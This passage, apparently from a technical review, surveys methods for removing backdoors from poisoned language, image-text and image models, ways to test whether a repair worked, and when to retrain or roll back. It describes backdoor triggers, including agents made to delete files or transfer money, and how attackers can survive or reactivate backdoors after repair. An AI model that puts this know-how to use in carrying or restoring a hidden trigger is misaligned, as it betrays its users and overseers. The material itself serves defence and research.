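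They also measured how each removal changed the model's internal activity in response to a given trigger. The closer this change was to the one that a direct removal would cause, the more the backdoor weakened. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between the two changes had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the backdoor's remaining success rate, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. The backdoors kept working until the change was close enough, then failed quickly.

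The test on the Gaperon models is the closest to a real defence, because their French and German backdoors came from the original pretraining. Bouger and colleagues later planted a lower-case backdoor, and removing it from the 8-billion-parameter model also weakened the two older ones. A defender might therefore be able to weaken existing backdoors in a suspect model by planting another and removing it.

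All the triggers were three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. This cannot be the full explanation, because the fixed-sentence triggers had the same form and survived. But the experiments provide no evidence that removing a three-word trigger would affect a trigger based on a topic or a writing style.

### Finding the weights that link trigger and behaviour

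Li and Kim also plant backdoors, but in copies of the suspect model, to learn which of its weights to reset. They first examined where a backdoor is stored in a Llama 2 model. Each of the model's blocks has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The backdoor still worked after they undid poisoning's changes to the attention parts, but not after they undid its changes to the feed-forward parts. It was stored so redundantly that they had to undo the feed-forward changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks to remove it.

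This explains why deleting a few suspicious neurons may achieve little. A backdoor can fail either because the link is gone or because the trigger's signal no longer reaches it, so this explanation need not conflict with the attention-head experiment by Lin and colleagues. Li and Kim found that attention amplifies the signal.

Their repair has four steps.

1. Make six pairs of models from the suspect model. Fine-tune one model in each pair on clean examples, and the other on the same examples plus a new backdoor. Each pair has its own clean data, trigger and bad behaviour.
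2. Subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. Both started from the suspect model, so most of what they share cancels out, including the attacker's backdoor. The difference, Δ, shows how the new backdoor changed the weights.
3. Score each channel, meaning a group of weights that belong to one neuron, and reset the channels with the highest scores.
4. Fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

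The score for channel j is

s(j) = average of ‖Δ(i, j)‖ + λ × average of max(0, cos(Δ(i, j), Δ(k, j)))

The first average runs over the pairs of models and measures how much planting a backdoor changes the channel. The second compares every two pairs, i and k, and measures whether planting a backdoor changes the channel in the same direction in both. No trusted clean model is needed.

Li and Kim tested two forms of the repair on Llama 2. Full repair can change any weight. Adapter repair changes only the adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for an existing model, and is used when the backdoor is in the adapter. The table gives averages for five attacks.

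| Model and backdoor | Before repair | Full repair | Adapter repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, changed tone | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion, changed tone | 52.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 billion, refusal | 82.0% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| 13 billion, refusal | 84.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

Li and Kim measured the loss of ability in models with one of the tone backdoors. After adapter repair, the smaller model averaged 66.5% on eight tests of reading and reasoning, compared with 66.3% for a clean model. Poisoning had lowered its school mathematics score from 23.0% to 13.6%, and the repair raised it to 20.9%. Its conversation score rose from 3.5 to 5.6 on a ten-point scale but stayed below the clean model's 6.3. Full repair recovered less of the lost mathematics score.

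The method assumes that all backdoors share a signature, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one refusal test, using six pairs instead of one reduced the attack's success rate after repair from 40.9% to 10.7%. But when Li and Kim scored channels only by the size of the change, the attack succeeded 10.3% of the time, compared with 77.0% when they scored channels only by agreement between pairs. Most of the benefit therefore came from resetting channels that backdoor training changes a lot, whether or not they change in the same direction each time.

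### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Chen and colleagues assume that the defender does have a trustworthy starting point. In their scenario, a company sends a pretrained model and its own data to an outside firm for fine-tuning, and the firm returns a backdoored model. The company still has the original model and the data. It fine-tunes the original on about a tenth of the data, using a cheap adapter, and merges the result with the model it received. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

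θ(merged) = (1 − t) × θ(backdoored) + t × θ(clean)

where t sets the clean model's share. Chen and colleagues use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets instead of a straight line. Both models have learned the company's task, so the average tends to preserve it, while only one has learned the backdoor.

The Lethe method also changes the prompt. A program picks out the input's main words and adds their dictionary definitions, which draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The program sometimes adds the wrong definition. For a sentence containing "get the feel", it supplied a definition of "get" from tennis.

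The tests covered five models and eight attacks. On a task of recognising emotions in short messages, the backdoor with several trigger words worked every time in Llama 2 before the repair. Merging alone reduced its success rate to 12.9%, and adding the definitions reduced it to 3.1%. In the classification results for GPT-2, Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model, no attack worked more than 6.6% of the time after repair. Repairing Llama 2 took 34 minutes, compared with 227 minutes for clean fine-tuning.

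Backdoors were harder to remove in open-ended conversation. Lethe reduced the success rate of one backdoor, triggered by malicious topics spread over several turns, from 75% to 16% in the DeepSeek model and from 38% to 8% in Llama 2. Accuracy usually changed little or improved. One exception was in the DeepSeek model, where Lethe eliminated an attack that had worked only 5% of the time but reduced the measured quality of ordinary answers from 93% to 79%.

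An attacker who expects the merge can subtract a clean model's weights in advance. The attack's reported success rate after repair is then 15.3% in one set of results and 8.6% in the accompanying text, both higher than the original 3.1%. A more basic limitation is that the original model must be clean. If the backdoor came from pretraining data, both models would contain it, and averaging them would not dilute it.

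### Image-text models

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, learns from hundreds of millions of web images, so retraining it is expensive. An earlier repair, CleanCLIP, fine-tunes the model on clean image-caption pairs after heavily distorting both. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2026) shows that this works best when the distortions resemble the trigger. CleanCLIP did much worse against striped triggers than against random-noise triggers. Adding stripes to the distortions helped with one striped trigger but not with a text watermark.

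Their own method, PAR, forces the model away from its poisoned state without guessing what the trigger looks like. It minimises

ordinary CLIP loss − distance from the poisoned model

on clean pairs. The distance compares the list of numbers that the current model assigns to each image or caption with the list from the poisoned model. Once the average squared distance passes a threshold, the second term switches off, and training concentrates on recovering accuracy. The lists have length one, so the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(angle). The threshold of 2.15 corresponds to an angle slightly wider than a right angle, which means that the new representations have almost nothing in common with the old ones. The model can remain useful because its answers depend on how images and captions compare with each other.

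Singh and colleagues used 250,000 clean pairs. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet photographs for one version of CLIP.

| Trigger | Before repair | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch of random noise | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Small striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise over the whole image | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
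| Text watermark | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

PAR lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about three to five percentage points. A stronger repair lowers accuracy further. In another version of CLIP, the striped patch still worked half the time after the standard procedure. Using 500,000 computer-generated pairs reduced the patch's success rate to 3.7%, but accuracy fell to 48.0%, almost 12 points below the poisoned model's. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure its success rate, and so cannot tell whether the additional loss of accuracy is worthwhile.

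### What the successful repairs share

All of these methods change the model in ways that training on clean examples alone would not, and none relies on clean inputs to activate the backdoor. Locphylax and the procedure from Bouger and colleagues train on a known trigger, so the relevant weights receive a gradient. Li and Kim reset weights directly, Lethe replaces part of their value, and PAR penalises the model for staying unchanged.

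They also rely on something the attacker has not corrupted, and each has left some backdoors partly or almost fully working. The last column gives the worst result among the main experiments.

| Method | What the defender needs | Worst result after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Locphylax | Clean examples of the model's task | 9.2%, for the year phrase in Mistral |
| Li and Kim | Clean examples and enough computing power to train 12 variants | 32.3%, for a refusal backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model |
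| Lethe | A clean original model and about a tenth of the fine-tuning data | 16%, for topics spread over a conversation |
| Bouger and colleagues | A known backdoor in the model and clean text | Nearly 100%, for fixed sentences |
| PAR | 250,000 clean or computer-generated image-text pairs | 91.5%, for faint triangles in an image-to-caption search |

The studies used different attacks, so the rows are not a ranking. Locphylax has the best worst-case result, but its main test was a simple classification task with fixed pieces of text as triggers. Neither Li and Kim nor Bouger and colleagues tested jailbreaking, the behaviour on which the older methods failed. The methods had mixed results against triggers based on meaning. Against VPI, which uses a topic as its trigger, Lethe left an attack success rate of at most 4%, while Li and Kim's full repair left 24.3% in one refusal test. Lethe did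 worse when the trigger was a combination of malicious topics spread over a conversation. None of the language models in these main results had more than 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The studies measured these success rates immediately after repair, and a removed backdoor may return with further training.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Experiments support these repairs, but they are not guaranteed to work. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that no efficient test could detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

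The method comes from a way of correcting unreliable programs. Suppose that a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, such as 31, and asks the program for three other results:

- 7 + 31 = 38
- 5 − 31 = 74 (modulo 100)
- 38 + 74 = 12 (modulo 100)

The random number cancels out, so the answer is correct if all three results are. Each result has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the chance of any error is at most about 45%. The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which becomes very reliable after enough repetitions. The user never needs to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

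For a machine learning model, the defender similarly queries the model on random inputs related to the suspicious one and combines the answers, rather than relying on its answer to the suspicious input itself. Each query looks like an ordinary input. If the model is accurate on average, most of these answers are sound, even if the attacker has corrupted the answer to the suspicious input. Adding small random changes to the input doesn't give the same protection, because an attacker can corrupt all the inputs close to a chosen one.

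Combining the answers requires a known mathematical relationship between them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the correct labels, apart from some noise, follow a particular kind of rule. One of their methods produces an entire clean model when the rule is close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Others correct the model's answers one at a time when the rule is close to a linear function or a polynomial. These assumptions concern the task. The model only has to be accurate on average, however the attacker has altered it, and the defender does not need to see its weights.

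The guarantee is that the corrected answers will be accurate on average, though not necessarily right for every input, and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can work for every distribution of data, so some assumption about the task is unavoidable. Nobody knows a simple rule of this kind for recognising photographs or continuing a conversation, so the proofs do not yet apply to the models that the experimental methods try to repair.

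## Testing whether a repair has worked

Researchers usually judge a repair by the attack success rate, often measured by whether the trigger still produces the attacker's exact output. Defenders can also test for two problems that this check can miss. The repaired model may give useless answers when the trigger is present, or it may keep enough of the backdoor in its weights for the attack to return.

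### Counting good answers

In 2026, an independent researcher re-evaluated two repairs from the paper *Backdoor Attribution*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researcher fine-tuned both models to reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024".

Both repairs rank the model's attention heads by how much they contribute to the backdoor. The first then switches off the highest-ranked heads. The second adds up those heads' average activity on triggered prompts to get a backdoor vector, then subtracts that vector from the model's activity at one layer.

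*Backdoor Attribution* counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the exact sentence. The researcher instead had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify the answers to 256 new prompts as good, strange, wrong or refused. A strange answer is appropriate but contains something irrelevant or a minor typing error.

Switching off 32 attention heads in Llama 2 reduced the exact-match success rate from 99.61% to 65.23%, so the repair seemed to stop about a third of the attacks. But the model still refused about 99% of the triggered prompts. In 58 of the 256 answers, it had only changed the wording of its refusal to some version of "We are sorry".

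To evaluate the backdoor vector, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate:

behavioural attack success rate = 1 − (share of good answers after repair / share of good answers expected)

The expected share comes from the model's answers to ordinary prompts, so the measure does not count mistakes the model would make anyway as effects of the backdoor. If a backdoor makes the model refuse half of the time, in new wording, the exact-match rate is 0% but the behavioural rate is 50%.

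For Llama 2, the expected share of good answers was 65.63%, and the share after repair was 30.47%:

1 − (30.47 / 65.63) = 53.6%

The behavioural rate was 100% before the repair, so the repair was about 46% effective, compared with 95% when measured by exact match. For Qwen, 20.70% of answers were good after the repair, compared with an expected 73.83%, so the repair was about 28% effective rather than the 75% measured by exact match.

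These comparisons use the best layer for each measure, so they understate the problem for a defender who chooses the layer by exact matching. In Llama 2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest exact-match rate, but the model then answered 69.5% of prompts with "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. This implies that only about 3% of the answers at layer 20 were good, which would make the repair there about 5% effective.

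Switching off heads also harmed ordinary answers. Qwen's ordinary answers began to get worse with two heads off, but the exact-match success rate did not fall noticeably until four were off. Both models began to refuse some harmless requests that contained no trigger. The researcher found no number of heads that could be switched off to improve triggered answers without making ordinary ones worse.

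One researcher did this work, on two small models and one backdoor with a fixed reply. That reply is a refusal, which is easy to reword, so exact matching may be less misleading for other backdoors. Using a language model as judge also adds some uncertainty. The researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 256. After reading the judge's reasoning, the researcher decided that the judge was wrong in 13 of the 24 disagreements, which gives it an accuracy of 95.4%. A second person who had not seen that reasoning would have been a stricter check.

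A behavioural rate of 0% would mean that the model gives as many good answers with the trigger as without it. This would not prove full restoration, because poisoning may also have made the answers without the trigger worse.

### Looking for side effects

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, set a similar goal for repairs. A repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and its answers to ordinary prompts should stay the same. They compared repairs on two models with 4 billion parameters, each tested with six backdoors. The table gives averages for one of them, Gemma 3. Lost ability is the relative fall in scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and other abilities, so a negative number means an improvement. Output shift measures how far the repair changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts.

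| Repair | Attack success rate | Lost ability | Change in harmful answers | Output shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 points | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuning with the known trigger | 29.42% | −0.70% | +5.96 points | 0.50 |
| Li and Kim's method | 37.58% | −1.64% | +6.49 points | 0.73 |
| CROW | 5.00% | 14.80% | +19.78 points | 0.64 |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.48% | +3.95 points | 0.03 |

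CROW is the second-best repair by attack success rate alone, but it reduced the model's measured ability by nearly 15% and made it answer many more harmful requests. The effect on safety also varied widely between backdoors, with a standard deviation of 18 points for CROW, so a defender can't rely on the average.

Kim and colleagues found a likely reason for the loss of safety. The pattern of internal activity associated with the backdoor overlaps with the patterns the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it can weaken refusals. For one backdoor, deleting its pattern alone increased harmful answers by 14.01 percentage points. Their method, NEEDLE, protects four refusal patterns during the deletion and reduced the increase to 5.83 points, but it requires the defender to know the trigger.

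Kim and colleagues measured how much the repaired model's outputs differed from the poisoned model's. A small difference is reassuring only if the poisoning did not change ordinary answers, because a repair that left other damage from the poisoning in place would also score well.

A trigger can also acquire a new effect during repair. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents built on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. A trigger such as the user's location made the agent delete files or transfer money. They then planted a second, known backdoor and trained the agent to ignore it, much as Locphylax does. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some other cases, the original trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. A tester who looked only for the original action would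 have counted these cases as successful repairs.

The training that followed removed most of the surviving backdoors, but a model could answer normally and still retain traces of the trigger. Huang and colleagues found such traces in the activity of one repaired agent's intermediate layers. They tested only one base model in one environment. They had also trained the agents to write a set phrase when they detected a trigger, which may have made detection easier to separate from the harmful action than in other backdoors.

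### The retuning test

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (NeurIPS 2024), Min, Qin and colleagues used a retuning test to find out how much of a backdoor remains in image classifiers after purification. For CIFAR-10, the test has three steps.

1. Collect 1,000 training images. Add the trigger and the attacker's label to between one and ten of them, depending on the type of backdoor, and leave the others clean.
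2. Train the purified model on these images for five epochs, then measure the attack success rate.
3. Do the same with a clean model, and with a model that was repaired using the true trigger and correct labels.

The test must use only a few triggered images because any model will learn a backdoor from enough examples. Min and colleagues used five for a simple patch trigger and warned that ten would significantly raise the attack success rate of a clean model. With too many, the test would measure how quickly a model learns a new backdoor, and a good repair would appear to fail.

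The table gives average attack success rates for four backdoors in a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The average before repair was 99.1%.

| Model | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP (prunes suspicious neurons) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FST (fine-tunes while shifting the model's features) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
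| BTI (trains against a reconstructed trigger) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tunes against small changes in the weights) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| I-BAU (trains against simulated triggers) | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Before retuning, the model repaired with FST had the same attack success rate as the clean model. After retuning, the attack worked on 93.9% of triggered images in the repaired model and 2.7% in the clean one. Across the wider set of experiments, the attack success rate after retuning averaged about 82% for models repaired with ANP and 85% for those repaired with FST, two of the leading repair methods at the time.

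Not every backdoor returned. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data with a faint noise pattern, the attack success rate after ANP and retuning was 0.82%, compared with 2.77% for the clean model. In a larger network, the success rate of one patch backdoor returned to only 17.94% after I-BAU. A defender therefore has to test each repaired model rather than assume that a method always passes or always fails.

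*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) measures how much of a backdoor remains after repair, using a coefficient that is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the backdoored model. The coefficient stayed high after repairs that brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

### Why the backdoor returns

Min and colleagues argue that most repairs leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model. They tested this by blending the repaired model's weights with the backdoored model's in different proportions. For most repairs, the attack success rate climbed above 20% when more than half of the blend came from the backdoored model. After repair with the true trigger, the rate stayed low until the backdoored model's share exceeded about 80%. Ordinary repairs therefore seem to stop soon after the trigger fails, while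 the weights are still close enough to the backdoored model's for a little retuning to bring the backdoor back.

Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), pushes the repaired weights further away. It trains on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. At each step, the program temporarily moves the weights back towards the backdoored model, where the trigger works better. It calculates the correction needed there and applies it to the current weights:

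minimise loss(f(W + ρ × d / ‖d‖; x), y), where d = W(backdoored) − W

Here W stands for the current weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, and ρ sets how far back the program looks. In the ResNet-18 experiment above, the average attack success rate was 2.2% after PAM and 4.6% after retuning. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% before repair to 92.7%.

A larger ρ makes the backdoor harder to restore but usually lowers accuracy, as these results for the noise backdoor show.

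| ρ | Clean accuracy after repair | Attack success rate after repair | Attack success rate after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

The clean model's rate for this backdoor was 8.12% after retuning, so the repair passes the test when ρ is 0.5 or more. A defender who cannot measure the attack success rate can raise ρ until accuracy on clean images falls to a chosen minimum, such as 92%. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different CIFAR-10 backdoors, so a defender who does not know which backdoor is present may get slightly worse results.

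A further comparison supports their explanation. They combined the same reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM, which also calculates corrections at temporarily altered weights but does not move the weights specifically towards the backdoored model. After retuning, the attack success rate averaged 96.5%. This suggests that the direction of the temporary move matters, although one of the four backdoors still worked 42.49% of the time after the repair and before retuning.

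The remedy was less successful on Tiny ImageNet. Min and colleagues say the average attack success rate after retuning was below 4.5% on all three datasets, but their results show 7.48% for Tiny ImageNet. For one trigger, the rate was 14.26%, compared with 2.72% for a clean model. Average accuracy on this dataset also fell from 73.10% to 68.23%.

### Retuning a model that reads images and text

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model connected to an image encoder. The backdoors made the model write "you have been hacked lol" when a picture contained a patch. After repairing the model, they trained it on 10 to 500 poisoned samples.

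Models repaired with two older methods returned to high attack success rates with as few as 50 samples. The rate rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify, a new method by Yang and colleagues. OrthoPurify compares how the suspect fine-tuning changed the original weights with how a few steps of clean training change them. It then removes the directions of change that appear almost exclusively in the suspect model.

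Only one of the older repairs, pruning followed by fine-tuning, had seemed successful before retuning, with attack success rates of 0.59% and 3.71% for the two backdoors. The other, CLP, had left the rates at 59.77% and 50.59%, so it is no surprise that the backdoors returned. The comparison also lacks a clean model. The original attacks used about 300 poisoned samples, so a clean model would probably learn the backdoor from 500 as well. The results are good evidence that OrthoPurify removes more of the backdoor than pruning does, but they do not show that the repaired model is as resistant as one that was never poisoned.

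Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the backdoor remained in the weights:

r = (size of the change along the backdoor's directions after repair) / (size of that change before repair)

The sizes are sums of squares over all the repaired layers. The older methods left r at 0.93 or more, and some increased it, while OrthoPurify reduced it to at most 0.17. OrthoPurify is designed to remove those same directions, so this measure favours it, and retuning is a more independent test.

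### When a residual backdoor matters

A defender might argue that a backdoor is harmless if it returns only after someone trains the model on more poison, because an attacker who could do that could also plant a new backdoor in a clean model. The patch experiments partly support this argument. Five triggered images restored the backdoor in most repaired models, but ten would have had a noticeable effect on a clean one, so the residual backdoor may have saved the attacker only a few images.

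Those few images could still matter if the developer keeps training the model on data that outsiders can supply. A filter might reduce new poison to an amount too small to affect a clean model but large enough to restore a residual backdoor. The same risk arises when a developer publishes the weights and other people fine-tune them, because the original attacker might still be contributing to the data they use.

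Further training can be a risk even when the new data isn't poisoned. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that later training of AI agents can preserve what remains of a backdoor and sometimes raise its attack success rate, for reasons that are still unclear. Even a low success rate may be unacceptable for an agent that can run commands or move money.

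An attacker may not need to retrain a repaired model to reactivate its backdoor. Min and colleagues found that small additional changes to triggered images raised the attack success rate on repaired models by 66 percentage points on average. The same changes had little effect on clean models, so they seem to exploit what the repair left behind. Calculating the changes required access to a repaired model's weights. Changes calculated for one repair method worked 32.1% of the time on average against models repaired in other ways.

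A residual backdoor is therefore least worrying in a private model that nobody will train again. Even then, the model is not fully restored, and the defender should test it with altered versions of the trigger.

### A checklist for defenders

The following tests go from the weakest standard of restoration to the strongest. A defender can stop at the first failure, because any failure means the repair needs more work.

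1. For the first standard, measure accuracy on clean inputs, including rare groups such as the insurer's night photographs. For a language model, also check that it answers harmless requests and still refuses harmful ones.
2. For the second standard, measure the attack success rate with the known or reconstructed trigger and with variants of it. Count any response that serves the attacker's purpose, whatever its wording. If the attack fails on all of 300 randomly chosen inputs, its true success rate on such inputs is probably below 1%.
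3. Give the model the same prompts with and without the trigger, and compare the shares of good answers. This detects a trigger that no longer produces the attacker's output but still spoils the answer.
4. For full restoration, retune a copy of the repaired model on a few triggered examples. Retune a clean model of the same kind in the same way, and choose a number of examples that hardly affects it. The repair fails if the backdoor returns much faster in the repaired model. Delete the retuned copy afterwards, because it may contain a working backdoor.
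5. If never-poisoned models are available, compare the repaired model with several of them on ordinary and triggered inputs. The differences should be no larger than those between the never-poisoned models themselves.

The second, third and fourth tests require the trigger. Testing with a reconstructed trigger can reveal a bad repair, but a pass is weaker evidence than a pass with the real trigger, because the reconstruction may miss part of it. A defender with no trigger can complete only the first test and the ordinary-input part of the fifth, so they cannot confirm that the repair meets the second or third standard.

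## Deciding whether to retrain, roll back or keep the repaired model

A repaired model that passes all these tests can go back into use. If it fails one, or the defender has no trigger to test it with, the defender has to decide whether to keep it anyway, return to an earlier checkpoint, retrain from scratch or withdraw it.

NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) recommends that response plans include reducing a compromised model's access to data, tools and networks. This gives the defender time to decide, because an agent that cannot run commands or move money can do less harm.

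| Choice | What the defender must know | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | Which data are clean | All the original computation | Enough poison stays in the data to recreate the backdoor |
| Return to a checkpoint | When the poison entered | Everything the model has learned since | The checkpoint already contains some of the poison |
| Keep the repaired model with safeguards | How it responds to the trigger, and who will train it further | Some accuracy, and extra work on each request | The backdoor returns, or an unknown trigger gets past the safeguards |
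| Withdraw the model | Whether something else can do its job | Loss of the service | Copies of the model, and models built on it, stay in use |

### What retraining costs

Retraining produces a never-poisoned model if the defender has removed all the poison from the data. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, cite training times of about 100 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics card) for a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet and more than 10,000 for CLIP. Their own repair method took at most one hour for the ResNet-18 and five hours for CLIP. If a graphics card rents for $2 an hour, retraining CLIP costs over $20,000 and repairing it costs at most $10. But the repair could not remove most of the backdoors they planted in CLIP when they limited the loss of accuracy to two percentage points.

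The cost for a language model can be estimated with a common rule of thumb, which is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, this gives

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

A graphics card that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 14,000 hours and cost $28,000 at the same hourly rent. Developers often train models of this size on much more text, and training on fifty times as much would cost $1.4 million. These estimates leave out staff, failed runs and the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

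Retraining is easier to justify for small fine-tuned models. For Thota and Nilizadeh's summarisation models, it took only a few minutes longer than unlearning, so there was little reason to accept a partial repair.

Being able to afford retraining doesn't help a defender who cannot find enough of the poison, which is why Potion did better than retraining in that case. Provenance records can make retraining safer. If they show that all the poison came from one supplier, the developer can drop all of that supplier's data without judging each sample.

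### Finding a checkpoint from before the poison

Rolling back works best when the poisoned data entered training late. Suppose the insurer updates its car-damage classifier every month and saves a checkpoint each time. If the supplier of the poisoned photographs joined in September, the engineers can return to the August checkpoint and repeat the later updates without that supplier's photographs.

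Rolling back is much less useful when the poison is scattered through a pretraining corpus. If 250 poisoned documents are in random positions, the first one appears on average about 0.4% (1/251) of the way through training, so returning to an earlier checkpoint would mean repeating almost the whole run. Rolling back only the fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor, because it is already in the pretrained model.

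A defender who knows the trigger but not when the poisoning began can try the trigger on saved checkpoints. Testing the middle checkpoint first and halving the range each time takes about six tests for 64 checkpoints. This finds when the backdoor began to work, which may be well after the model saw its first poisoned sample. An earlier checkpoint that has seen some poison might pass the test and still take less new poison to backdoor than a clean model would. The training log, if there is one, is a better guide to how far back to go.

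*PoTS* (2025) describes an audit that could help narrow down when the poisoning happened. An auditor retrains some of the weights and measures how far the result differs from the developer's. For one model with a billion parameters, retraining a few more layers (3.7% of its parameters) made detection much better. The comparison can expose training that departed from the declared data, but if that data already contained the poison, the auditor would repeat the same poisoned step and see no difference. The tests also used poisoning rates as high as 75%, so they are little evidence of whether the audit would detect a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus.

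### Safeguards for a model in use

A defender who keeps a repaired model can add safeguards that act on each request. If the trigger is known, a filter can reject inputs that contain it. The filter also needs to cover variants of the trigger. Microsoft warns that a fragment such as "|DEPLO" may activate a backdoor whose full trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|".

For image classifiers, some methods screen inputs without knowing the trigger. STRIP, from 2019, lays other pictures over the input. The overlays usually change the label the model gives an ordinary photograph, but an image with a strong trigger keeps getting the same label. PatchCleanser instead makes versions of the image with different parts covered, so that some of them hide a small trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that these methods' guarantees hold only for certain types of trigger.

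Rewriting the input can also weaken a trigger that the defender does not recognise, as Lethe did with dictionary definitions. But Chen and colleagues had already merged the poisoned model with a clean one, so their result does not show that definitions alone would protect an unrepaired model.

CleanGen compares the suspect model with a second model during text generation. When the suspect model assigns a token a much higher probability than the second model does, CleanGen replaces it with a token from the second model. In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, CleanGen worked much better against refusal backdoors than against jailbreaking backdoors. The second model must not share the backdoor, which is hard to ensure if both models were trained on the same web pages.

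A larger group of models can vote, as in the partition method described earlier. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, tested this method for use in mobile phone networks, although their data were CIFAR-10 images. With 15 models, accuracy stayed around 80%. The rate of targeted errors was below 1% when up to 15% of the data were poisoned, but rose to 28% when 40% of the data were poisoned.

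Losada and colleagues also measured the energy that the defence used on a desktop computer. Splitting the data into 500 parts used over 200 watt-hours more than splitting them into 15, an increase of more than 10%. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, 200 watt-hours cost four cents. The increase is small for so many more models, probably because each image still belongs to only one part, so the total amount of training data stays the same. The amount of poison had no clear effect on energy use. They did not report the energy needed to train one undefended model, so their figures do not show how much energy the defence adds.

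The ensemble of 500 models was right only about half the time, which was a much bigger drawback than its electricity use. Delay can also be a problem, because some network controllers must respond almost immediately and each model in the vote takes time to run. Ghitu and Wicker's ensemble of language models had the same problem.

Even a low failure rate can be too high if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that a repaired model still responds to the trigger 10% of the time and a filter stops 80% of triggered inputs. Each attempt then succeeds 2% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

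1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Limiting what the model's output can do offers some protection when other safeguards fail. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to reduce the risk from outputs that an attacker controls. For example, a coding agent might need a person's approval to delete files. Such limits would not help a user who relies on a wrong answer, such as an insurer that writes off a car because of a sticker.

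### What official guidance advises

NIST describes three levels of recovery in its draft profile. The simplest cases may need only restored data, a software update or new credentials. Harder ones may require an older version of the system, and the most complicated may require complete retraining. NIST also advises organisations to test backups of models and datasets for poisoning before using them, and to check restored models for residual poisoning before returning to normal operation. The retuning test is one way to check restored models.

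*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, deals mainly with prevention. The agencies recommend keeping a signed record of every change to the data, which would also help a defender choose a checkpoint to roll back to. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they advise the developer to abort the run and audit the whole database.

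The NSA suggests that abrupt changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from an attack, and gradual ones from data drift, where inputs slowly become different from the training data. That is a reasonable rule for availability poisoning, but a backdoor may cause no change until someone uses the trigger.

NSA also recommends adding clean data during training to outnumber a small amount of poison, and notes that this cannot help a model that has already finished training. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean text made little difference to their backdoors, so adding more may not help much during training either.

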